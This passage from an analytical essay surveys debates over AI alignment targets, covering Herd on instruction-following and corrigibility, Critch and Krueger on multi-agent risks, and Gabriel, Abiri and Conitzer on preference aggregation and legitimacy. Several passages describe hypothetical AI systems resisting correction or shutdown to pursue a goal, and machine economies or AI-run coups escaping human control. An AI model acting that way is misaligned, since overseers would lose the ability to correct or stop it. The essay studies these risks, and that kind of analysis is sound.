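Seth Herd makes a related case for a narrower target in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). Herd expects the developers of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) to say that it will be safe because it follows their instructions, rather than because they trained it to follow human values. Developers already train chatbots in large part to follow instructions, and doing the same with AGI would let them keep control of it. Herd would probably choose this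 target over human values for a first AGI, but would protest that nobody should be building one yet.

The main attraction is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Suppose two developers both forget that people value privacy. One gives a system a fixed set of values and lets it act on them. The other builds a system that follows instructions, and a police chief tells it to reduce crime. Both systems put cameras in every home. The first has a reason to resist changes to its values, because it would then stop promoting the ones it has now. The second should remove the cameras when the chief tells it to. Its operators can also instruct it to be honest about its intentions, to predict the results of major requests and to check before acting. Developers of such a system have less need to get everything right on the first real attempt.

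This is a good reason to begin with instructions, but only if the system is correctable. Herd points out that training a system to carry out its latest instruction may make it resist correction. If its top priority is to fetch the coffee, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because then it wouldn't fetch the coffee. It would still have a reason to avoid shutdown if developers made following the *next* instruction its top priority, because it can't follow that instruction either once it is switched off.

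Herd suggests fixing this by ranking the system's goals. Its first priority should be to shut down if told to, its second to remain open to future instructions, and its third to carry out the latest one. Herd admits this feels like a clumsy hack, though current language models are fairly good at ranking several goals. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. A system with several aims and a memory could reason about how those aims fit together, remember its conclusions and gradually change what it is trying to do.

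Even if all this works, a system that follows instructions serves whoever is allowed to instruct it. The police chief can have the cameras removed, but the people being filmed can't. If the chief doesn't see a mistake as one, it will stay in place, however correctable the system is. So the claim that people can reverse errors about values depends on which people have that power.

Herd calls the people whose instructions count the "principals" and asks how the system would recognise them as impostors get better, who would take over if they died, and how the system would resolve conflicting instructions if authority rested with a group. Herd has no good answers but doubts that this will stop anyone from trying. Principals may also give foolish or malicious instructions, and Herd thinks this danger grows as more people control more AGIs, since AGI would probably favour those who attack first.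 Herd sees early government control as the only realistic way to limit the spread. But limiting the number of people who control AGI means choosing who they are, which raises much of the question that instruction-following was supposed to postpone.

One commenter on Herd's post objected mainly that the approach doesn't help with conflicts between principals. The commenter expected users to find many more ways to ask for things that harm other people as AI becomes more capable, and didn't think developers could list them all in advance or handle them by ranking some instructions above others. A system would have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires some ability to understand and apply human values. The commenter therefore thought developers would need value alignment sooner rather than later. Herd replied that developers might well try to combine value alignment with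 instruction-following, but had expected them to prioritize instructions to preserve corrigibility.

### Leaving the question to reflection or to later AI

Neither Herd nor the commenter wants instruction-following to be the final answer. Herd hopes the first AGI will only have to follow instructions well enough to help people solve value alignment. A related proposal is a "long reflection", a period after the immediate dangers have passed in which humanity works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. The two proposals could be combined, since AI systems could advise people as they reflect.

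This view appeals to people who think the target question is hard, because future people would know more, have better advice and perhaps be under less pressure to beat a rival. In his interview with Filan, Christiano gave a further reason to leave some problems alone. He expects change to accelerate until a couple of years bring as much of it as hundreds of years once did. People today might describe a nuclear war in that period as a risk from AI, which he compared to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thinks of such conflicts as problems for a later civilisation run largely by AI systems. For things to go well, those systems must look out for human interests along the way.

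But Christiano made an exception for risks that come early in the transition, before AI systems are competent enough to help much with them. He most feared risks to reflection itself. AI could change how people talk to one another and think about what they want. A society might then settle on values that its members would once have rejected, and because they would be content with the result, nobody would be able to notice the error and try again. He said that if a world with AI and a world without it came to different views about what is good, he would be scared and would not know which was right.

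This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on later reflection, and intent alignment may not do much to solve it. If someone asks an AI system for the best arguments for what they already believe, an aligned system may well provide them. Millions of people could make such requests every day without getting any better at deciding together what they want.

There may also be little time. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. If he is right, the period in which AI can give excellent advice and people still make many of the decisions could be that short. People would need to protect a long reflection before that period ends, because they couldn't insist on one after losing control.

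In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the challenges created by advanced AI to future AI systems. According to Forethought's summary, AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. The dangers include AI-enabled autocracies and a race to grab resources in space. Autocracy seems to be a clear example of a challenge that can't be left to AI, since an autocrat could have brilliant AI advisers and never ask them how to share power.

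Their recommendations include spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. They also want the politicians and company heads with the most power over superintelligence to be responsible and accountable, and want work on AI tools for collective decisions to start before the period of rapid change begins. None of this requires anyone to choose an aggregation rule for a superintelligence. These steps would help keep that choice open, so people who want to defer it have a particular reason to support them.

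Thomas Cederborg, whose objection to the parliamentary model Yudkowsky accepted, goes further and argues for studying possible targets themselves. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) describes this as asking what would happen if developers successfully implemented a proposed "Sovereign AI", roughly one that acts on its own judgement without waiting for instructions. He grants that this research can't reduce most of the extinction risk from misalignment. But it can reduce other serious risks without finding a good target, because learning that a proposal is dangerous is useful even when nobody has a better one.

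Someone can accept this and still want to defer the final choice. A plan to reflect for fifty years could fail after two if, for instance, a government loses patience or believes a rival is about to install its own target. The people in charge might then choose whichever proposal sounded fairest, and someone would need to have checked it already.

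## The view that rules for many people are needed for survival

Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former MIRI researcher, thinks conflicts between users could kill everyone even if each AI system does what its user wants. People who want to postpone aggregation expect that users of such systems can settle their conflicts much as they do now. Critch described the problem in a long report with David Krueger, then drew his own conclusions about research priorities in the 2020 post that Christiano, Kosoy and others answered.

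### From one person to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They sort delegation by the number of people and then the number of systems:

- *Single/single*: one user asks one chatbot for a satire.
- *Single/multi*: a shopkeeper uses one system to order stock and another to set prices.
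- *Multi/single*: a hundred raters with different tastes shape one chatbot.
- *Multi/multi*: rival firms run trading programs that buy from and sell to one another.

An institution can also count as a "single" person if its members agree closely enough for the system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger don't specify when this is the case. A board that votes 5 to 4 to close a factory might count as one person for the closure but as several for the retraining budget.

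Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful single/single system won't stay single/single. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival labs will try to build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

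The thesis leaves open whether researchers need to prepare in advance. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban CFCs only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms reacted to one another and made US share prices fall suddenly. Critch and Krueger make the value judgement that it is wise to study multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the solutions, but they don't claim to know which example is the better guide.

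### Harm that is nobody's fault

Critch gave everyday examples in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. One is pollution, which works like the overfishing by the fifty captains. Alice drives to get to work on time, and everyone shares the harm. In another, a patient gets a huge bill because nobody checked the insurance. The doctor, the clinic's staff, the insurer and the patient could each have prevented it, and none of them wanted it. Critch thinks human extinction is most likely to happen this way, through side effects of many systems with different owners.

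The argument that large-scale harm could lead to extinction depends on what Critch and Krueger call human fragility. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. An economy run by machines could therefore change the Earth in ways that kill people and leave the machines running.

Critch told stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whoever performs each part, as wars and economies often do. In his "production web", automated companies trade with one another until their network needs nothing from anyone outside it. Competitive pressure keeps it going, so replacing one company with another changes little. Christiano asked when a company aligned with its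 shareholders would use its resources against their interests, since it too would be automated, trade in the network and produce as efficiently as it could. Critch's pollution example suggests an answer: a company can serve its shareholders at every step while they lose more from what all the other companies do.

These stories support multi/multi research in general more strongly than they support research on preference aggregation. If everyone would rather drive less than breathe filthy air, an aggregation rule has no conflict to resolve, because any rule that respects unanimous preferences produces the same result. People still need a way to hold one another to driving less. Aggregation matters when they have to decide who cuts back and by how much.

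Critch also calculated how safe each step must be if AI systems and their owners take a million steps, such as releasing a system into a new setting, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To be 55% sure that all the steps are safe, people need each one to be about 99.99994% safe, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. This assumes the risks are independent. If a million copies of one model are either all safe or all unsafe, being 55% sure that one copy is safe is enough.

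The same calculation applies to a million people who each use one assistant, so it also supports making individual systems extremely reliable. Christiano noticed this. Critch had asked how anyone could know that a step that was safe the first thousand times would be safe a million times as conditions change. Christiano replied that this is basically the question robustness researchers try to answer, and Critch had rated robustness research very low.

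### Critch's scores

Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions without ranking them. In his own post, Critch gave ten existing fields scores out of 10, which he called entirely subjective. "Helpfulness" is how much additional contributions to the field would help existential safety. "Neglect" is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed. The table shows seven of the ten fields, with the simplest setting each applies to. "Zero" means the research need not involve people.

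| Field | What researchers try to do | Setting | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Infer what people want in a form a system can act on | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | Keep a system reliable outside the conditions of its training | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
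| Fairness | Make a system's decisions fair on some definition | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Turn individual preferences into group decisions by algorithm | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for a system's effects | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

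Critch's scores depend on more than the number of people or systems involved. Interpretability, a single/single field, gets an 8, partly because Critch thinks rival companies and countries could make agreements more easily if they understood one another's systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets a 2 because he expects companies to use it mainly to release fleets of fast-moving machines. He rates accountability highly because he hopes that researchers who worry about opaque products will start to worry about opaque companies. He points out that drug companies need certification and outside audits to work with viruses, while private AI labs had no similar requirements when he wrote. Computational social choice ranks just below interpretability and accountability, so aggregation is not at the top even of Critch's list.

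He believes companies will pay for the work he scored lowest anyway. People often give this as his reason for the two lowest scores, but it mainly explains why he expects little neglect. In the interview he said that alignment and robustness would get plenty of attention because they are profitable, and that work that is "both hard and not profitable" would be neglected. His example was getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. One country's regulator can make Uber's and Waymo's cars cooperate, but no regulator can do this for the whole world.

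He gives these fields low *helpfulness* scores because he thinks progress in them brings forward the release of powerful systems, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about those systems. He says the same about alignment research in general. He still recommends such work to people who want to learn from it.

This reason depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases a system once it makes no more than one serious error in 10,000 tasks. Better robustness research helps the company reach that standard sooner, but customers still receive a system with the same error rate. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, the research would lead them to release a system that was somewhat slower and more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating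 it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered evidence from actual releases, which might have settled the disagreement.

### Governance demand

Critch bases his high scores on a theory of how technical research affects politics. He uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure on companies to make AI have or avoid some effect on society, for example to make it fair or keep it from causing human extinction. Companies can resist this pressure by claiming that nobody knows how to do what the public wants, and legislators are reluctant to require what looks impossible. If computer scientists anticipate a demand and publish a way to meet it, that claim is harder to defend.

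Suppose a parliament wants the users of any very large chatbot to have a say in its rules. The company that runs the chatbot can truthfully say that it can't comply if nobody knows how to combine ten million opinions without letting a small organised group hijack the result. It can no longer give that reason once researchers have tested a method. Critch thinks fairness and interpretability research meets demands that people already make, while computational social choice prepares for a future one. He insists that researchers shouldn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if doing so would help the cause.

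Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of research was holding back regulation. Companies that sell diagnostic equipment containing AI must document each step of development, and a regulator can audit the records and block the sale. In his view, governments could apply the same measures to other powerful AI systems without any new technique. This seems right about oversight in general. It is less convincing about the chatbot example, where an auditor could confirm that the company had consulted its users but might not know whether the consultation procedure was any good. Another commenter asked Critch for more developed examples of important demands that a lack of research would delay, and Critch's argument needs them.

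Daniel Filan complained that the post seemed to assume that public demands on AI companies are usually good, when regulators often favour the companies they regulate or restrict things they don't understand. But he thought that letting more people make demands would probably help prevent extinction in particular, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's dangers. Critch answered that he valued the European Union's data protection law because it had started governments deciding what companies may do with data. He also valued fairness research, partly because people fight less when things are fairer.

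The commenter Nisan used the theory to argue against Critch's low scores. With better alignment techniques, governments could more easily insist that companies not release products that do things nobody wants. The required error rate in the earlier example might then fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If research can make stricter rules politically possible, alignment research can too, and a score of 1 looks too low.

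### The five-step forecast

Critch's case for computational social choice in particular is a forecast in five steps:

1. Developers learn to make powerful AI that does what an individual customer wants. They come under pressure to sell it, since sales bring in money and information, while keeping it to themselves would look antisocial and annoy politicians.
2. These systems therefore spread widely, in what he calls the "alignment revolution".
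3. Unless people work very hard to keep society simple enough to understand, it becomes too complicated for them to follow. They lose much of their ability to hold the world economy to account.
4. Events move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms have to govern other algorithms. People could in principle agree to slow down instead, but Critch doubts that present law is developed enough to manage such an economy.
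5. Present law is nonetheless much better than the replacements that many computer scientists suggest. The new tools should come from the parts of computer science that best understand how hard it is to write down a society's values, and computational social choice is the most mature of these.

Critch says he could be wrong about the second step. If one system pulled far ahead, its owner might never need to sell it, and most of the later steps would not follow. A reviewer of the post thought this explained much of the difference between Critch and people at MIRI, who tend to expect the first project to build human-level AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. Kosoy's scenario of a minority with absolute power also becomes more likely if developers don't sell.

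The fifth step seems the weakest. An aggregation rule combines people's judgments, but by the third step people no longer understand what is happening well enough to judge it reliably. A perfect voting rule wouldn't help ten million people who can't tell which of two trading systems is poisoning a river. Critch accepts that present methods are far from adequate and recommends a paper by Seth Baum that warns against treating social choice as a complete solution. Critch mostly claims that this field, more than others in computer science, makes researchers think about how a whole society fits together. That is a good reason to recruit them, but a much weaker reason to expect their voting rules to govern the economy.

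He also argues, independently of the forecast, that if people leave questions about social choice to future AI systems, they will be worse at checking whether the answers are reasonable. This is an objection to the plan to defer such questions to better-informed successors with AI advisers, because the successors would have to recognise bad advice. It supports keeping the field alive and competent, but perhaps not much more.

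### How large is the remaining risk from single systems?

Critch listed two ways in which alignment research could help humanity survive, and he disliked both. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI's effects on the world, but this ignores how complicated the interactions are. Or someone could use aligned AI to police dangerous technology, which he thought amounted to taking over the world to make it safer. Christiano pointed out that the list omitted the standard argument. AI systems far more competent than people might try to do things that nobody wants, and developers can make this less likely if they can control what their systems try to do. Christiano's two default routes, through organisations and existing institutions, were meant to deal with much of the rest.

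Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for an alignment research newsletter, liked it as an account of how technical work could prepare for future regulation. He thought the main disagreement was about the relative size of the risks. He read Critch as trusting commercial incentives to produce systems that are robust and understand preferences, and as expecting governance to be much harder, and he disagreed with that ranking.

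Shah had previously estimated a 10% chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment if people motivated by the long-term future made no special effort to prevent it. His estimate was that low mainly because companies already have strong incentives to avoid such failures. So he and Critch might agree about the incentives and disagree mainly about whether ordinary governance will handle the remaining problems, with Shah much more optimistic that it will.

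But accepting Shah's figure would be a problem for Critch, who wrote in a 2021 reply that he wanted to reduce existential risk to a level such as 3% or 1%. If a 10% risk remains after companies have done what is profitable, even perfect governance of everything else would leave the total at 10%. For Critch to reach his goal, either the special effort that Shah left out must work or single systems must pose much less risk than Shah thought. A score of 1 for alignment research is consistent only with the second possibility, unless the research does more harm by speeding up releases than it does good.

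In one reply, Critch put "the plurality" of his probability of existential failure on problems other than single systems being misaligned with their users or creators. In another, he put the majority of his probability of extinction from AI on the kind of process described in his 2021 stories. Both estimates leave room for a substantial risk from misaligned systems. The estimates on each side are personal judgments, and neither side derived them from a model that the other could check.

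### What they agreed on in 2021

After Critch published his stories, Shah compared one, in which the catastrophe resulted from a failure of coordination, with a similar story in which it resulted from a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought that both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that the stories would not be very plausible if either failure were fixed. Critch agreed. If they were right, each kind of research could prevent the same catastrophe, and the best choice would depend on which failure is easier to fix.

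Shah's best guess was that technical researchers would do slightly more good working on intent alignment, other things being equal. He added that this mattered less than which topic a given person found more interesting, and Critch enthusiastically agreed that interest mattered more. Critch objected that almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation or multi/multi delegation, but he said he had never meant that people should stop working on alignment. Shah said Critch had convinced him that it wasn't very important which field was better at the margin.

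Christiano replied that Critch's wording had come close to saying that people shouldn't work on alignment. He added that he wasn't claiming alignment was the most important thing to work on, and that he supported many ways of helping society cope with future challenges. But neither multi-agent reinforcement learning nor computational social choice "would be near the top" of his list. The two largely agreed that more people should work on coordination, but Christiano still didn't think studying aggregation rules was the way to do it.

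### Did companies do the work?

Critch was right that companies would take up preference learning. In a 2017 paper he listed as an example of the field, Christiano and colleagues trained systems on people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Developers now train chatbots on people's comparisons between replies.

His forecast was stronger than that. His neglect score measures missing progress, so a 0 for 2030 means the field will by then have made all the progress he thinks it needs. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee this. A company has good reason to fix a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, since customers notice and leave, but less reason to look for a flaw that doesn't show up in tests or ordinary use. Nisan said he would accept Critch's view of alignment research if any product that passed a company's internal review, and didn't immediately provoke lawsuits, would also be aligned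 well enough not to end the world, but he didn't think alignment was that easy.

Critch made a similar distinction in the Future of Life Institute interview. He expected thousands of people to spend their careers on the kinds of AI safety for which the public holds large companies responsible, and he worried about everything else. He was thinking of geopolitics and failures of coordination between industries. But a flaw in a single system that no customer or court can detect until it is too late may be just as hard to fix and just as unprofitable to look for.

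## The view that the choice already distributes power

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Critch argue mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. People who hold the fourth position think that developers already exercise power over the public when they decide how a chatbot should behave, and that this power needs a justification whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

Several authors supply parts of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

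- P1: Developers can steer the AI systems they release to a useful degree.
- P2: In training these systems, they already combine many people's judgments.
- P3: The result affects what very many people can find out, get help with or obtain.
- P4: Those people didn't authorise it.
- Conclusion: The choice of how these systems behave needs a justification now.

The argument also relies on the moral assumption that anyone who holds power over others must be able to justify it to them. Few people reject this principle in general, but there is disagreement about whether a chatbot's refusals are the kind of power it covers.

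### How well the premises hold up

P1 requires only limited control over a model. A developer who can get a model to write mild satire most of the time has enough control for the argument to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute this, since they deny only that anyone can aim a *superintelligence*.

The problem remains when a system is steered poorly, because someone has to bear its errors. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of crime-prediction software. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been. It sends more officers to heavily policed areas, they make more arrests there, and the next version learns from those arrests. The police may have wanted only to reduce crime, but residents of those areas are harmed by the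 mistake and have the least chance of correcting it.

The evidence for P2 comes from how companies train chatbots. They fit a scoring model to raters' choices between replies, then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that this method assumes a single true score behind everyone's choices and treats the rest as noise. In the satire example, 60 of the hundred raters preferred B to A. The scoring model would learn the same thing if all hundred preferred B and each had a 40% chance of choosing A by mistake. So developers do aggregate preferences, but in a way that hides disagreement among the raters.

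Some developers instead write down a list of principles (a "constitution") and have another model judge replies against it. They still have to decide who gets a say in what the list contains. Gabriel similarly argues that when systems learn values by watching people, someone must choose whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists.

The argument works without P2, though, which is the only premise about aggregation. If a chief executive had written every rule alone, without consulting any raters, the public would have at least as strong a complaint. The argument can therefore show that developers need a justification without showing that a better aggregation rule would provide one.

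P3 is a matter of degree. Abiri (2026) writes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that "AI systems already govern", because they rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims for benefits. A chatbot that refuses to write a satire hardly governs the user, who can try another chatbot or write it themselves. But a job applicant can't choose which system the employer uses, and a limit that seems trivial in one conversation may matter across a hundred million. Abiri would require public rule-making only for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal and administrative decisions, and Gabriel thinks that less powerful AI may not need public endorsement.

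As for P4, customers agree to terms of service and can leave, but the members of the religion in the satire example did not agree to anything. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who create, use, regulate or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they don't.

One could object that a newspaper editor also decides what thousands of people read, and hardly anyone thinks the readers should have authorised those decisions. Many people would call it censorship if a public body wrote the paper's rules. Abiri, drawing on legal scholarship about online platforms, answers that the largest intermediaries are more like infrastructure than like a newspaper. Whether that is true depends on how many comparable systems people can choose between. If good models became cheap and plentiful, the argument would be weaker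 for chatbots, though not for the employer's software.

### Aggregation or political oversight?

Researchers who accept something like this argument disagree about what should be done. Conitzer and colleagues want aggregation because they think that choosing raters carefully and combining their judgments openly would make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely supported.

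Gabriel looks for fair principles instead of the true moral theory. He argues that even someone who had found that theory couldn't convince everybody else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful AI would impose it on them. He considers three ways to find principles that people could accept for their own different reasons.

The first approach Gabriel considers is to look for existing agreement, for example on human rights. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But the largest share of those documents came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing them. The second approach is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might insist that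 it benefit the worst-off most.

The third is to combine individual views, and Gabriel distinguishes two versions. An AI could continuously add up people's preferences, or people could settle on its principles through discussion and voting. He sees serious obstacles to the continuous version. People's preferences are often inconsistent, impossibility theorems like Arrow's apply, and maximising the satisfaction of preferences ignores how fairly the benefits are distributed. His closing recommendations include democratic processes but not continuous aggregation. A vote still needs an aggregation rule, and Gabriel admits that the same paradoxes may reappear when people choose how to vote. He supports voting anyway because it can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, which a good argument for the principle can't do.

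Others want a broader approach to safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Lazar and Nelson complained that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They thought the technical agenda couldn't answer critical questions about AI, and they called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar describes this approach in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing AI's risks in the context of the wider systems AI is part of. In November 2023, Lazar helped bring AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, similarly describes safety as an "ongoing, unsexy struggle"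 rather than a technical alignment problem.

LaCroix reaches a related conclusion by treating AI as a case of delegation. When one person acts for another, things can go wrong because the goal was badly stated, because the person delegating can't see what the other is doing, or because several people want different things. An aggregation rule helps with the last of these at most. So LaCroix also wants audits, incident reports, liability and public participation. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", instead of whether it is aligned.

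| Source | Main proposal | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and colleagues | Use social choice theory to select raters and combine their feedback | Aggregation |
| Gabriel | Find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair | Democratic endorsement, with doubts about continuous aggregation |
| Lazar and Nelson | Study AI's risks within the social systems around it | Broader oversight |
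| LaCroix | Manage misalignment through lasting institutions | Broader oversight, with aggregation as one tool |
| Abiri | Have public institutions write and revise the rules for important systems | Broader oversight |

### Legitimacy as an aim of its own

Abiri gives the fullest account of what a justification would involve. He bases it on legitimacy in the sociological sense, which depends on what the public believes. On this definition, a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a full legitimacy crisis, because people also want to know what right someone had to set its objectives.

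His main evidence is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a few firms should make the rules. This is suggestive, but social media isn't a clear example of a system that works well and lacks only authorisation. Many people were angry about what the platforms did, such as increasing polarisation, and might have minded the firms' power less if the results had been better.

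Meta's response is a better test. The company, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body with a charter, which reviews decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. Abiri grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but he thinks they can justify only *how* the company moderates speech, not why Meta, or a board it created, should have so much power over public debate. A chatbot company that invited its users to vote on its rules would face the same question if it could cancel the vote.

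Abiri also discusses research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri concludes that published, stable rules help but aren't enough, especially in democracies.

The finding also raises a problem for his aim. If legitimacy is a matter of what people believe, a regulator can increase it without making the power any more rightful. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", where organisations display procedures that change little. He says such displays backfire when people recognise them as theatre, but a sufficiently convincing display wouldn't. Explaining what is wrong with that display requires a standard that doesn't depend on belief, such as Gabriel's requirement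 that nobody simply impose values on others.

Abiri proposes that a legislature, an agency or an industry body under public supervision adopt a constitution for a model, publish its reasons and revise the constitution in public. Citizens' panels could deliberate on the content, and people affected by a decision could challenge it before an impartial reviewer. For models used worldwide, a national or municipal forum would write the basic rules and other places would add their own, because he doubts that a single global settlement would be recognized everywhere. But a Kenyan whose chatbot follows basic rules written in California may not feel that the public wrote them, whether they came from a company or a city council.

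Disputes between governments and developers show how hard the question can be. Suppose a defence ministry buys access to a model whose developer forbids its use for mass surveillance, and the ministry demands that the developer drop the restriction. The ministry answers to an elected government, while nobody elected the developer. Yet many citizens might trust the restriction more than they trust the ministry, because the ministry would be watching them.

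On Abiri's view, the legislature should decide in public what the ministry may do, subject to review by the courts, rather than leave the two sides to settle it in a private contract. The legislature could use a survey to learn what citizens want, and a good aggregation rule might make the survey more informative. But the two sides disagree about who has the final say, not about how to count citizens' opinions. A count can settle who has the final say only if some law or agreement makes it binding.

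### Christiano's question about the powerful

Christiano asked Kosoy why a small group that already held power would want to use a fair method. He also suggested that firms and governments might for some reason be unable to use AI to represent their shareholders and citizens, or that AI might make government too complicated for them to keep doing so.

A better method could help an institution that wants to represent people but doesn't know how, though it does little when the institution is unwilling.

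Kosoy answered that much depends on how the power of AI grows with investment. If one project's system is far more powerful than all others, Kosoy thought it must either be democratic by design or have very robust access controls. If there are many powerful systems but far fewer than there are people, firms and governments would use their money to gain power through AI until everyone else became irrelevant, unless regulation spread control more widely. Kosoy compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence, which makes other laws possible. If ordinary people's own AI systems were together as powerful as those of firms and governments, nobody would need a system that serves many users at once, although people's separate systems would still have to cooperate.

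So even for Kosoy, who favoured building aggregation into AI, a fair way of combining preferences matters most in the first case, where access control is an alternative. In the second case, the main task is to get regulators to act while they still can.

The clearest example is a seizure of power, which could lead to the AI-enabled autocracy that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Suppose a president gradually replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president's office. Earlier would-be dictators needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some might have refused. The AI systems won't refuse unless their developers have built them to.

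Aggregation has little to contribute here. Nearly everyone outside the plot would vote against it, so almost any rule that counts everyone would reject it. Their protection depends on whether the systems refuse illegal orders, whether outsiders can check for hidden instructions, and whether courts and the legislature have comparable systems of their own. As with Critch's example of pollution, people agree on what they want but lack a way to enforce it.

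Governments can also impose safeguards without choosing a formula for combining preferences. Abiri cites a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office that required US federal agencies to consult the public, monitor AI systems that affect people's rights, and provide human review and remedies for those systems' harmful decisions. Consultation gives people a voice, but someone wrongly denied a benefit mainly needs human review.

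Voting formulas matter as well as access rules, audits and law, because someone has to decide who gets access, and in a shared institution that decision needs a rule. Suppose a parliamentary committee of nine must approve any change to the instructions of the president's AI systems, and the president's party holds five seats. Under simple majority rule, the party can approve any change alone, but under a two-thirds rule it needs at least one opposition vote. Here the aggregation rule is itself a check on power, and changing it could decide whether the check works.

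This is as much preference aggregation as combining a million raters' opinions is, but it requires different expertise. The committee's designers need to know who might bribe or threaten its members and whether the president can ignore it, which they can't learn from a theorem about voting rules.

### What a workable method could add

The best reply to Christiano applies Critch's idea of governance demand to fairness. A fair method doesn't have to appeal to the powerful if someone else can make them use it. For example, a company that dominates the chatbot market still has to obey courts.

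Conitzer and colleagues describe procedures that seem specific enough to enforce. In the basic version of current training, one rater judges each set of replies. They suggest that a panel rank the same replies instead, and that an explicit aggregation rule combine the rankings before training begins. An inspector could ask who was on the panel, which rule the developer used and whether the training data match the result. The usual method has no separate aggregation step to inspect.

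The choice of rule also affects how easily people can cheat. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters scoring a reply out of ten. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. If the third rater says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what that rater wanted. The median is 6 either way. A law that required public input but let the developer average the responses might give influence to whoever exaggerated most.

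Another of their proposals would be harder to defend as a source of legitimacy. Developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a reply, then combine the predictions for a sample that matches the affected population. This could correct for a shortage of older raters, for example, and might produce better results than asking a small panel. But the people whose ratings the model predicts haven't taken part. If Gabriel is right that voting matters partly because it shows actual endorsement, an accurate forecast of someone's vote can't replace the vote itself.

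A developer could also keep most of its power while following any of these procedures. In the satire example, someone had to write replies A, B and C before the raters could rank them. If the developer had shown only A and C, C would have won by 60 votes to 40, and nobody would have learned that the raters preferred B to both. The developer also decides which topics go to a panel. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals raise legal and political questions that need separate research, and control of the agenda seems to be one of the more important ones.

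A fair procedure also might not stay fair. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* predicts that struggles over who controls AI will become more intense, and argues that they have been rare so far because few people have seen such control as an important kind of power. If that changes, interest groups will have more reason to fill the panels with their supporters and lobby whoever appoints the members. If the method is published, opponents can at least cite it when this happens, and a court can enforce it.

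The reply to Christiano therefore works only while the powerful are subject to law. Most AI companies today seem to be, so a workable method of aggregating preferences has real value. But the method depends on courts and regulators to enforce it, and it would do little to preserve them.

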